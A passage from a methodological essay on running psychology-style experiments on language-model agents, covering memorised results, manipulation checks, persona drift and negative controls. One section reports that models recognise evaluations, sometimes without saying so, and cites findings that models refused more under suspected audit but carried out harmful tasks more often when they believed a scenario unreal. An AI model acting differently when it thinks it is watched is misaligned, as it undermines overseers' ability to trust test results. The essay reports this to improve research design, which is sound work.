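Offers between 30 and 40 are therefore the informative ones. But the same model played both roles in each game, and for seven of nine models the second player never received an offer in that range. To solve this, Bin Tareaf gave every model the same series of offers from 10 to 50. Only a small version of DeepSeek R1, the one model trained to reason, put its threshold where the new payoffs required. It rejected offers up to 37 over 95% of the time and accepted those of 40 or more.

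Qwen3-32B looked most like a model following a remembered result. Under the new rules it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, and so lost 7 and 3 points. It also showed some sign of recall in a repeated game where players choose whether to cooperate. People often stop cooperating in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation was always the better choice. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds.

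Several models followed neither the payoffs nor the human pattern. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even an offer of 10 points when rejecting it would have earned 40. A failure to respond to new payoffs therefore doesn't prove memorisation, because the model may not be working out the payoffs. Only one of the 12 models was trained to reason, so these results are also weak evidence of how the leading models would play.

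A result that looks like memory can also come from the prompt. In another game, agents had to settle on a shared name from a list of ten, and six models agreed almost at once. Bin Tareaf first concluded that they were retrieving a known result. But every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the models were choosing the first one. When each agent saw its own random order, they usually still converged but took longer, so the shared order explained part of what had looked like contamination.

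One suggestion in the audit is to remove the knowledge altogether by using models trained only on old text. One such model, Talkie-13B, was trained on text up to 1930, so it should know nothing of Asch's experiments. If it followed a group that was plainly wrong, it could not be recalling those experiments. If it did not follow the group, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model differs from current ones in many other ways.

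### When a model knows it is in a test

A model can suspect a test without knowing which experiment it is in. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that someone is testing it, or behaves as if it does. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told safety researchers it thought they were testing it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, whose system card came out in September. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it. He expects future versions to be aware all the time unless OpenAI changes its approach.

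OpenAI also studies a broader behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight outside its scenario. Researchers can look for this in the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI warns that it may not remain visible there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the reasons why observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

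It is hard to predict whether suspecting a test will make an agent conform more or less. An agent that thinks someone is testing its accuracy has a reason to stay with Rome, while one that recognises Asch's experiment may switch to New York. Bose cites research in which models refused more requests when they suspected an audit, but carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they thought the situation was unreal. If some agents conform more and others less, the average could look normal even though recognition affected many of the answers.

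### Asking agents what they suspect

Psychologists often ask participants at the end of an experiment what they thought it was about. Researchers can easily ask an agent the same question, but its answer is weak evidence of what it recognised during the task.

The audit told models to forget their previous instructions, say whether the design replicated a social experiment, and name the phenomenon that the user was "studying on you". This question reveals that there is an experiment to find, so a model that had treated the Rome question as ordinary geography could reread the transcript, notice the five identical wrong answers and name Asch. The audit question measures whether a model can identify an experiment when told to look for one, which is useful for screening prompts but doesn't show that the model suspected anything when it answered the Rome question.

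Outside the experimental session, Bin Tareaf asked twelve models whether they recognised each game, and their answers did not predict any of the behaviour. The sample is too small to rule out a modest relationship, but the result does not support using such answers to measure contamination.

A few changes would make the question more informative. The researcher should ask it in a separate copy of the session, after the agent has given its final answer, so that it cannot affect the behaviour. It should start in an open-ended form, such as "What was this task about?", before any mention of experiments. The researcher should put the same question to agents in the control condition and to agents doing ordinary work. If agents who have just checked a spreadsheet also report that they were in a psychology experiment, the question is producing the suspicion.

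Spontaneous remarks are better evidence, since no question prompted them. An agent that mentions Asch in its reasoning before it answers has recognised the experiment. But an agent may also recognise it without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks does not rule out recognition.

Removing the suspicious agents from the analysis can introduce bias. Five wrong answers about a city are more likely to arouse suspicion than five remarks about a favourite season, so the researcher would remove more agents from the treatment condition than from the control. The agents left in the two conditions would no longer be comparable. Bose had a similar problem with refusals in an experiment on group favouritism. In one version, gpt-oss-120B refused to take part in 24% of trials without a persona but in about 2% with either persona, so any comparison of the remaining answers mixes differences in favouritism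 with differences in willingness to answer.

It is safer to keep every agent and vary how recognisable the experiment is. In the Rome example, one version could present the five answers as those of other participants in a study, and another as entries in a shared file that the agent has to check. Each version would need its own control condition, because people checking a file may seem better informed than participants in a study. If the group's effect is similar in both versions, recognition of the experiment is unlikely to be the main cause.

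## What does a passed manipulation check show about a language model?

Suppose the researcher in the Rome example wants to know whether a wish for approval makes agents conform. Every agent sees the five wrong answers, but half also have the sentence "The group's approval matters to you" in their prompt. Before the agents answer again, the researcher asks them, "How much does the group's approval matter to you?" Agents with the added sentence rate it 6.5 out of 7 on average and agents without it rate it 2, so the manipulation check passes.

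The researcher might take this as support for any of three claims:

1. The agents registered the sentence.
2. The sentence made approval matter more to them, in whatever sense something can matter to a model.
3. That change made them more likely to switch to New York.

A factual question about the prompt is enough to test the first claim. In *No Harm in Checking*, Kane and Barabas (2018) argue for factual checks in online experiments, where people may not be paying attention. A language model processes the whole prompt, so skimming is less of a concern, but the model can still disregard part of what it has processed.

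Researchers usually run a manipulation check to test the second claim. Psychologists can't set people's anxiety directly, so they threaten people with electric shocks and then ask them how anxious they feel.

A passed check is not enough evidence for the third claim. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), people and four models watched one player divide 30 points with another, and could give up some of their own points to cut the divider's earnings to zero. In people and in all four models, unfair divisions led to more negative emotion ratings, and a statistical analysis attributed part of the effect of unfairness on punishment to emotion. But the ratings and the punishment are only correlated. A model could infer from a 20:10 split that a negative rating fits and, independently, that punishment is deserved.

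### The debate among psychologists

*On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* (Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey in which more than 75% of social psychologists thought a manipulation check necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) disagrees, mainly because a check can itself affect participants and change what it is supposed to measure.

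In one experiment, sadness lowered people's satisfaction with their lives, but not if the researchers first asked them how they felt. The question apparently led people to connect their sadness with the experiment rather than with their lives in general. A check can also create an effect. In another set of experiments, how easily people could recall something influenced their judgements only if they had first rated how easy it was.

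Moving the check to the end creates a different problem, because measuring the outcome first can change how participants answer the check. Someone who has punished an opponent may no longer feel angry, or may conclude that they must have been angry because they punished. Hauser and colleagues recommend running the experiment with and without the check, using measures that participants don't notice, or testing the treatment beforehand in a pilot study. Few researchers took such precautions. Of 204 articles that reported a manipulation check, 180 used a verbal one that always came at the same point.

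Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, defend manipulation checks on logical grounds. Testing the prediction that approval-seeking increases conformity requires a treatment that changes approval-seeking. If the treatment doesn't change it, a null result is not evidence for or against the prediction, and a positive result must have some other cause. They therefore want researchers to design better checks instead of leaving them out.

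They also criticize the checks that researchers use. They reviewed the 2018 issues of a leading social psychology journal and found some kind of check in half of the 143 experiments. Many of these checks only tested whether participants remembered the instructions, or made the purpose of the study obvious. Only nine experiments tried to show that the treatment had changed the intended variable without changing others that could explain the result.

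The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Both prefer unobtrusive measures and pilot studies to a blunt rating scale in the middle of an experiment, and Fiedler and colleagues accept that not every experiment needs its own check. They differ mainly on what to do by default when a check might interfere. Hauser and colleagues would often leave it out, while Fiedler and colleagues would look for a better one or run it in a separate condition.

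The worry about interference applies strongly to language models. When Liu, Dai and colleagues left out the emotion ratings, participants punished less. The ratings had a larger effect in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about the same effect in o3-mini as in people. They take this as causal evidence that the models use emotion to make moral decisions, but asking for ratings may simply have cued the agents to treat feelings as relevant. Either way, a researcher who used the ratings as a manipulation check would have measured more punishment than the agents would have given without them.

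### Passing by repeating the prompt

In the approval experiment, the sentence "The group's approval matters to you" is still in the agents' context when they answer the check. A rating of 6.5 may therefore just be a correct answer about the prompt. If so, the check supports the first claim, that the agents registered the sentence, but not the second.

Human experiments can have a similar problem. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* discusses experiments that ask participants to recall an event in which they lacked control. If participants then rate how much control they had in that event, a low rating shows that they recalled the right kind of event, but not that they feel powerless now. The problem is worse for language-model agents because the treatment is often a sentence that states the answer to the check.

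Caring about approval can explain why agents switch to New York only if it affects choices that the sentence does not mention, and the researcher has to look at those choices to find out whether it does. If an agent playing a role has no attitude beyond what is in its prompt, "caring about approval" can only mean repeating the prompt, and the researcher has no reason to expect to learn anything about conformity from the rating.

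A check can also fail when the treatment has changed behaviour. Post-training can suppress first-person claims about feelings, so an agent might rate the importance of approval at 1 in both conditions while switching much more often in one of them. Such denials can be easy to reverse. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes experiments on Llama 3.3 70B that strengthened or weakened internal features related to deception and role-play. The model almost always said it had subjective experience when these features were weakened, and mostly denied it when they were strengthened. This shows that the answer can depend on something other than the state in question, though it does not establish which answer is true.

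### The neutrality gap

In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that correctly reports what its persona prompt says also chooses accordingly. In their main example, the prompt describes a user who either likes or dislikes risk, and the model makes two choices for that user. One is between a region with variable sales and one with stable sales, which should depend on the user's attitude to risk. The other is between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one, which the experimenter wants to be unaffected by that attitude.

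The prompt either leaves out the user's taste in colour, states a preference for vivid or muted colours, or says that the user has no consistent leaning. Ren and colleagues then reverse the attitude to risk and measure how far the choice of phone case moves:

sensitivity = | P(tangerine, user likes risk) − P(tangerine, user dislikes risk) |

A model that chooses tangerine 20% of the time for both kinds of user has a sensitivity of zero, so it counts as neutral even though it favours the other colour. Ren and colleagues counted a choice as shifting if its sensitivity was above .15, or 15 percentage points. They tested five open-weight models on 477 cases built from 40 questions, then tested four of those models and one other on 160 new questions. Some of the questions replaced risk with patience, and colour with sound or page layout.

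| What the prompt says about the second attribute | Cases that shifted, by model | New questions that shifted, by model |
|---|---|---|
| A definite preference | 0 to 3.6% | At most 1 of 320 comparisons |
| No preference | 37.7 to 76.3% | 51 to 81% |

Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. Confusion about risk did not cause it, since the models' choices still depended on risk where they were supposed to.

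The models also understood the statement of neutrality. Ren and colleagues compared each model's report of the preference stated in the prompt for the second attribute with its choices on the 160 new questions. In 515 of the 800 model-question pairs, the model reported the neutral preference with at least 90% accuracy and still shifted its choice by more than .15.

This can distort the result of an experiment. In another test, the models chose between two investment funds for users with no colour preference, and the prompt said that the brochure colours were random. When the riskier fund had the vivid brochure, changing the user from risk-averse to risk-seeking made the models 95.0 percentage points more likely to choose that fund. When it had the muted brochure, the effect was 69.5 points, so an irrelevant colour changed the estimated effect of risk preference by 25.5 points.

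That figure is an average, and two of the five models had little or no gap. But Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B had large gaps even though they correctly reported the lack of a colour preference at least 97% of the time. A researcher who relied on these reports would have concluded that colour had been controlled.

Experiments on the models' attention suggest why their choices did not match their reports. When a model compares the options, it attends directly to the description of the user's attitude to risk, and a statement of no preference does little to counteract this. Blocking this attention reduced the unwanted shifts by 72 to 88%, but also removed most of the effect of risk on the choices that should depend on it.

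The forced choice may be partly responsible. A model with no colour preference still has to pick a phone case, and the attitude to risk may be the only information in the prompt that could influence its choice. Allowing the models to say they were indifferent was not a good solution, because it either left large shifts or, in OLMo-2-32B, reduced the intended effect of risk to less than 30% of its normal size.

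The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether the shifts are unrealistic. People who like risk might choose brighter phone cases even if they say they have no preference. The approval sentence might still have an effect, since definite preferences almost completely controlled the matching choices in the study. But the researcher would have to learn this from the agents' choices, because an agent can give an accurate report and still make choices that ignore it.

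### Four possible results

If the researcher assigns the approval sentence at random and runs enough sessions, there are four possible combinations of check and behaviour.

| Check | Switching to New York | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Changed | The agents registered the sentence, and it changed their behaviour. | The sentence may have worked as an instruction to agree, without any change in approval-seeking. |
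| Passed | Unchanged | The agents registered the sentence, but it had no detectable effect on this task. | Approval may not affect conformity, the rating may only repeat the prompt, or the task may be too easy for anything to change the answer. |
| Failed | Changed | The sentence changed behaviour in some way. | The rating may have missed a real change, or the sentence may have worked through something other than approval. |
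| Failed | Unchanged | There is no sign that the sentence did anything. | The idea that approval increases conformity remains untested. |

When the check passes and behaviour changes, random assignment already shows that the sentence caused the change. The rating adds little because it does not show how the sentence did so, or that approval-seeking caused the conformity.

A change in behaviour still counts as a result when the check fails, because the manipulation still caused it. Only the explanation is in doubt. The researcher also should not regroup the agents by their ratings. Hauser and colleagues describe how the psychologist Stanley Schachter did this in the 1950s, when a treatment meant to cause anxiety had little effect on average. Participants who rated themselves as anxious differed from the others in their wish for company, but Schachter had not assigned them to be anxious, so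 other differences between the groups could explain the result.

The agreeable persona discussed earlier passed its manipulation check by raising self-reported agreeableness, but it barely affected sycophancy. Two agent experiments show how much the interpretation of such a result depends on the check.

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked small open-weight models to imagine and describe a scene that would cause anger, anxiety, sadness or happiness, without naming the emotion. The models then rated the emotion for pleasantness and intensity. The ratings were roughly where people place these emotions, although two of the six models barely distinguished anger from sadness. Ho and colleagues made good use of the check by leaving those two out of the main experiment.

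The other four models played the Iowa Gambling Task, a series of 100 choices among four decks of cards. Two of the decks offer larger wins but lose money in the long run. Mood affects how people learn this task, but the induced emotions made no significant difference to the models' scores in most comparisons. Anger had effects in some settings, but not always in the same direction. With one agent design, it made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier and gpt-oss-20b settle later.

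The check in this experiment doesn't establish that the models were in an emotional state, because the ratings may measure how well the models identify the tone of a text. A model that has just described someone stealing a colleague's work can identify the scene as angry even if the word "anger" never appears. If that is what the ratings measure, the experiment shows that an emotional passage in the prompt has little average effect on how these models gamble. It doesn't show what effect an emotional state would have, if they can have one.

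Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, avoided self-report by asking outside judges to check the treatment. They studied Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify and vote out opponents with hidden roles. The treatment rewrote one player's messages with a narrower or wider range of vocabulary and sentence structures, keeping the content the same. Two language models and two human researchers compared passages written in the different styles. After a third person settled the researchers' disagreements, the human judgements matched the intended difference in 57 of 62 pairs.

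Li and colleagues then ran 1,445 replays of days from 30 games. The rewriting hardly changed the other players' trust in the speaker. On a scale from 1 to 10, trust ratings moved by an average of 0.62 points without any rewriting, because the model's answers vary by chance, and rewriting added about 0.01. The narrower and wider styles each changed about 4 percentage points more of the votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but neither difference was significant after correction for the number of tests.

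The judges' comparison is better evidence than a self-rating that the treatment text differed as intended. But the judges saw two passages side by side, whereas the players saw only one version, one message at a time, so the players may not have noticed the difference. The difference may also have been smaller in the games, because a DeepSeek model rewrote the messages there, while the passages in the check came from Qwen3.5-27B. The result is still relevant to whether this kind of rewording affects trust, since that question does not depend on whether the players noticed the rewording.

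### Better checks

The simplest improvement is to paraphrase the question. Instead of asking how much approval matters, the researcher could ask, "Would it bother you if the others thought your answer was foolish?" This prevents an agent from answering by copying a phrase from the prompt, but the agent can still easily work out which answer fits it.

Questionnaires have the same weakness, according to *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025). Software that compares the meanings of texts could match 77 to 81% of standard questionnaire items to the right trait from their wording alone. The study rewrote items to make the trait less obvious, so that "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In all four pairs of models, post-training changed the answers to the rewritten items less than it changed the answers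 to the originals. Four pairs are too few to be confident, but the result suggests that models answer partly according to which trait they recognise.

An indirect measure infers the variable from the agent's behavior instead of asking about it. For example, the agent could write a short message to the group, and raters who do not know its condition could score how hard it tries to please. Hauser and colleagues suggest something similar for people, such as counting how often they write "we" instead of "I". Such a measure is harder to pass by repeating the prompt, but an agent might still write a friendly message because that suits the character in the prompt, and then insist on Rome. The measure also needs to be different enough from the outcome. If raters count agreement with the group's answer as a sign of approval-seeking, the check and the outcome measure the same thing.

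Placebo text uses the same words without applying them to the agent, as in "The group's approval matters to Participant 3." If this raises the agent's own rating as much as the original sentence does, the increase comes from the words themselves, not from what they say about the agent. If it does not, the researcher has ruled out simple word repetition, but the agent may still have understood the original sentence and reported it accurately. The placebo may also have a real effect, because an agent could infer from it that approval matters in this group.

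The researcher could also vary the strength of the treatment and see whether ratings and switching rise together. This does not help much if the prompt says that approval matters "slightly", "moderately" or "a great deal", since the agent can translate those words directly into numbers. Varying the situation without mentioning approval is better, for example by having the group decide on one, five or ten of the agent's future tasks. But a steady rise can still have the wrong cause. In the steering experiments in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, surface cues accounted for most of the effect of task instructions on behaviour at every dose.

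### Asking in a discarded copy

With a language model, the researcher can avoid the timing problem that Hauser and colleagues describe. The researcher copies the conversation just after the treatment, asks the check question in the copy, records the answer, and then continues the original conversation. Because the check comes before the outcome and never enters the original agent's context, the two can't affect each other.

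The software that Liu, Shang and colleagues built for rerunning human studies can do this, but only if the researcher switches off memory for the question; otherwise, the check is intrusive.

Copies also allow checks that are impossible with people. The researcher can ask each question in a separate copy, so that earlier questions do not influence later answers, or make copies at several points to see whether the treatment's effect fades. The check can use exactly the same model and prompt as the main experiment, whereas a pilot study with people has to use different participants.

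But a discarded copy solves only the problem of interference. The approval sentence is still in the copied prompt, so the agent can pass by repeating it, and a model trained to deny feelings will still deny them. Martorell and Bianchi found that the question can change the model's state, so the rating may describe a state that the model never enters in the original conversation.

Ratings from copies also can't show that agents who care more about approval conform more. If the researcher makes the copy before an agent has written anything, every agent in the same condition has an identical conversation up to that point. If one agent then gives a rating of 7 and another gives a 5, they differ only because the software sampled different tokens at random. The software samples tokens separately for the original conversations, so within a condition the ratings and the switching will be unrelated,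 apart from chance, even if approval-seeking does cause the conformity. Any correlation across the whole experiment would come from the difference between the conditions, which the researcher already knew about.

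## Did the treatment change only what it was meant to change?

A manipulation check tests whether a treatment made the intended change, but a treatment can pass it and still change something else that affects the outcome. In experiments on people, random assignment removes much of this worry. It spreads traits such as athletic ability and pessimism about evenly across the conditions, and no treatment can change participants' ages or where they grew up.

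A persona prompt for a simulated person may state only an age and a sex, and the model infers the rest of the character from everything in its context, including the treatment. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that the same persona prompt can therefore produce different people in the two conditions, which they call user drift.

### Two coaches and one persona

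Suppose a company compares two AI health coaches by having a model play the same user, a 30-year-old man, with each. One coach asks technical questions about his training, and the other talks about physical activity in general terms. To keep the conversation coherent, the model may play a serious athlete with the first coach and a less active man with the second. If the less active man reports more satisfaction, the second coach may be better, or the less active man may be easier to please.

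Lin and colleagues express the problem in the notation of causal inference. L stands for the attributes in the persona prompt, X for all the character's attributes (including the hidden ones), A for the treatment and Y for the response. Y(1) and Y(0) are the responses that one person would give with and without the treatment. The experimenter wants to know the average treatment effect, where E means the average:

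average treatment effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

In a randomised experiment on people with attributes L, the average response to treatment a is a sum over every possible set of attributes x:

E[Y(a) | L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | L)

The first factor is how people of type x respond to the treatment, and the second is how common they are. The second factor does not depend on a, because the same mix of people enters both conditions. A model produces something else:

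E[Y | A = a, L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | A = a, L)

Here the model reads the treatment before it fills in the rest of the character, so the mix of simulated people depends on the treatment.

In the coaching example, suppose that athletes always rate their coach 4 out of 7 and everyone else always gives a 6, whichever coach they have. The true effect of the technical coach is then zero. But if the model plays an athlete 50% of the time with the general coach and 80% of the time with the technical one, the averages differ:

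| Coach | Athletes | Others | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.0 |
| Technical | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 |

The technical coach appears to lower satisfaction by 0.6 points. Drift can also hide a real effect. If the technical coach raised everyone's rating by 0.6 points, both averages would be 5.0.

### Why a treatment says something about the person

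Models learn from text about a world where people are rarely assigned things at random. For example, people who get technical advice about training are more likely to be athletes, so the advice is evidence about who is receiving it.

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) shows that changing one product's price can also change what a model assumes about other prices. GPT-4o mini played a shopper looking at one of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the normal one. When the researchers raised the price, the model also reported a higher price for a competing product and for the shopper's previous purchase, which today's price could not have affected. The simulated demand was also implausible, because the model's willingness to buy first rose and then fell as the price went up, whereas human participants bought less.

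Gui and Toubia blame an ambiguity in the prompt. A sentence stating a product's price could mean that someone set that price or that the shopper happened to find the product at that price. Only the first reading matches an experiment. Under the second, the price is informative about the shop and its customers, and a model that uses this information is answering a reasonable question, but not the one the experimenter meant to ask. Better models will not necessarily solve the problem, because the two readings can require different answers to the same prompt.

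### Negative control outcomes

Nobody can observe all of a simulated person's hidden attributes, so Lin and colleagues borrow negative control outcomes from epidemiology. These are measures that the treatment should not change. If one changes anyway, something other than the intended treatment differs between the conditions.

According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (2026), a good negative control must also be affected by the same unmeasured confounding as the outcome of interest. For the coaches, "Had you ever run a marathon before you met this coach?" would be a sensible question. The coach cannot change a real person's answer, and the answer depends on whether the character is an athlete. Blood type is just as fixed but unrelated to being an athlete, so asking about it would probably miss the drift.

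To measure the change, Lin and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in how often each answer occurs:

total variation distance = ½ Σ | P(answer z | A = 1, L) − P(answer z | A = 0, L) |

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If the shares of athletes are 80% and 50%, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The bias in the treatment effect also depends on how differently athletes and others respond. Here their ratings differ by 2 points, so the bias is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points. If their ratings were the same, this drift would cause no bias.

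The distance is also never negative, so chance differences push it above zero even without drift. If a persona answers a yes-or-no question each way half the time, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.10 with 30 answers per condition and about 0.25 with five. A researcher should compare the measured distance with what two identical conditions would produce.

### How much do simulated people drift?

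Lin and colleagues tested six models: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma-4-31B, the much smaller Gemma-3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of Qwen3-30B. Most models played 100 personas for 30 trials each, but Gemini played only 10 for 5 trials each. Each persona initially consisted of an age and a sex.

In a survey experiment, the simulated person read a statement about immigration that stressed either border security or immigrants' economic contribution, then said whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority for the government. In two other experiments, the person discussed a book or a film with an AI recommender that spoke of it either positively or negatively, then said how likely they were to read or watch it.

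The negative controls included questions about the person's race, citizenship, political party and ideology. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation. The distributions of answers differed substantially between conditions for most models in all three experiments. The main exceptions were GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, whose answers hardly differed between conditions in the film experiment.

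Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring a character from context. The film results fit this idea, but in the survey the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, drifted most. GPT-OSS-20B often refused to answer demographic questions, and the analysis recorded each refusal as "unknown", which may also explain its low figure. If a model mostly refuses in both conditions, the distributions will look alike whatever character it is playing.

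Some of the survey controls are weak too. Five of them asked about other government priorities, including terrorism, and a statement about national security could easily change a real person's answer about terrorism. Race and citizenship are better controls, because reading a sentence about immigration cannot change them. *Negative controls*, a methodological review, warns that a control can shift even when the main result is not confounded, and can stay unchanged because opposing biases cancel.

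These negative controls are themselves self-reports by a simulated person. After reading about border security, a model asked for the person's race may invent one that suits the passage. In the branch where it answered the main question, it may never have settled on a race. A shift in these self-reports therefore shows that the treatment changes how the model fills in the character when asked. That is good reason to suspect that the same change affected the main answer, but not proof. A behavioural control would help. For example, the simulated person could plan a free weekend, and raters who don't know the condition could judge whether the plan looks like an athlete's.

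### Does a more detailed persona help?

If drift comes from unstated attributes, stating more of them should reduce it. Lin and colleagues added attributes in rounds. In each round, they asked each simulated person two more questions in both conditions, picked one of the resulting sets of answers at random, and added it to the persona in both conditions. They then restarted the experiment and measured the drift again.

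The first questions covered region, income, education and marital status. In the survey, these details increased the drift for several models, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3. The drift fell once the researchers added religion and religious attendance, and fell further when they added questions about the survey's topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. The estimated treatment effects changed over the early rounds and then levelled off. For books and films, adding details reduced the drift for some models but changed it little or not at all for GPT-OSS-20B.

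Lin and colleagues conclude that relevant attributes work better than generic ones. This is likely, but they always added the attributes in the same order, so the later questions may have helped partly because the persona was already longer.

Some of the targeted questions could also remove part of the true effect. One asked how the person saw immigration's impact on the local economy, which was also the subject of one of the treatment statements. If the statement works by changing this belief, fixing the belief in both conditions blocks the effect the experiment is meant to measure. A stable estimate after many rounds could therefore mean either that the drift is gone or that the persona now determines the answer.

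Adding detail can cause other problems. When Gui and Toubia told the model the price of a competing drink, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, unlike real shoppers. In another test, they increased the number of variables describing the shoppers from 14 to 30. The error compared with real choices first fell and then rose, perhaps because the model gave weight to details that people usually ignore.

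Adding detail to the prompt also works poorly when the attribute to hold constant is a lack of preference, as in the neutrality gap that Ren and colleagues found. Even with long life stories in the prompts, 40.5 to 71.1% of their cases still shifted. Stating a definite preference prevented the shifts but could weaken the treatment. When the prompt stated a taste for the less intense option, Qwen3-32B kept only about 82% of its normal response to the attribute under study.

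Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt explained that the price was drawn at random and that the customer did not know this. The error fell for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. But the revised prompt also asked the model to predict a customer's choice as an expert instead of playing the customer, which may account for some of the improvement. The method suits forecasts better than experiments on agents, because explaining a conformity study to an agent tells it what is being tested.

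Research on people suggests a compromise, since they also read more into a treatment than its author intended. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Calling it a democracy led respondents to picture a richer, whiter and more Christian country. Adding details to the description reduced the differences only on those details and closely related ones. Making the treatment look accidental within the story worked better. In that version, the country remained a democracy if its president survived a shooting and fell to a military coup if the president died.

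The coaching experiment could use the same idea by stating that the app assigns its coaches by lottery. The model could then infer less about the user from the fact that the coach is technical, and the prompt would not have to mention an experiment. Lin and colleagues did not try this, and it needs the same checks as any other remedy. In a study of subsidised childcare, Dafoe and colleagues found that a lottery reduced the differences in background beliefs but did not eliminate them.

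### Realistic averages can hide an uncertain effect

Researchers can easily overlook drift if they check only whether simulated people give realistic answers within each condition. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026) illustrates how little such a check can establish about a treatment. GPT-4.1 played 16 personas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The treatment was the chance of another round, either 10% or 90%, and a higher chance gives players more reason to cooperate. Nakajima described this chance in two wordings and used human data to set a broad target range for first-round cooperation, from 36 to 63%.

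| Wording | 10% chance of another round | 90% chance of another round | Difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34.9% | 43.2% | 8.3 (−17.1 to 33.0) |
| Second | 42.7% | 50.5% | 7.8 (−18.1 to 33.0) |

Three of the four averages fell inside the range, and the other missed it by 1.1 points. Yet the intervals for the treatment effect run from a considerable fall in cooperation to a very large rise. They are wide partly because each persona played only six games per condition. More games would narrow them, but the realism check did not require a precise estimate.

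The check is weak even without sampling error. If both averages only have to lie between 36 and 63%, any effect from −27 to +27 points can pass. The averages were also easy to get right, because Nakajima had given half the personas mostly cooperative traits. Across the four conditions, those personas cooperated 62 to 87% of the time, and the others 8 to 18%. A panel split evenly between the two groups will average somewhere in the middle however it responds to the treatment.

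Nakajima did not test whether each persona remained the same person across conditions, so drift may have affected these differences too. Li and Ji (2026) made a much larger comparison with human data in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They found that three models predicted individual responses almost as accurately as simple regressions did, but made about twice the error on treatment effects.

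### When the model itself is the subject

If the agent has no persona, the treatment can't replace one simulated person with another. The weights are the same in every condition, so if the researcher varies only the prompt, a reliable difference in the output is an effect of the prompt on the model. It is still uncertain which feature of the prompt caused the difference. The agent in the Rome example might switch to New York because five peers chose it, or because it takes five identical wrong answers as a sign of a trick question. Dafoe and colleagues found a similar problem in people, whose picture of the country changed although they were still the same people.

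A difference between conditions may have nothing to do with the treatment's content. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing a sentence instead changed 14.1%. The two figures were statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not good evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

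Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every treatment with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. When they reanalysed a study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method can still detect real effects, and they used it to find a clear gender bias in how a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies. The direction of the changes matters as well as their number, since a treatment that always shifts answers the same way is different from one that shifts them in various directions.

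A prompt change that looks harmless can sometimes have a large effect. In one of Nakajima's tests without a persona, GPT-4.1 cooperated in 0 of 40 first-round choices. After Nakajima reworded and moved the sentence that gave the chance of another round, the model cooperated in 37 of 40. If a researcher had used one version in the control condition and the other in the treatment condition, this difference would have looked like a large treatment effect.

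Even without a persona prompt, a model plays a character, the assistant it became in post-training, and the treatment can move it away from that character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of three open-weight models that separates the default assistant from other roles. The models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. A reply's position along this direction depended mainly on the user's latest message.

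An emotional treatment could therefore change a questionnaire score by changing which character the model adopts when it answers. In a study of how the model behaves with distressed users, this change of character is part of the effect. It is a rival explanation if the researcher wants to claim that the treatment changed only one particular attitude. With an open-weight model, the researcher can check for the change without relying on self-report by measuring the activations along this direction in both conditions.

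## How can a researcher tell which explanation fits a gap between report and behaviour?

Some gaps between self-report and behaviour are statistical artefacts. A researcher should check for these first, because doing so usually takes less work than running a new condition.

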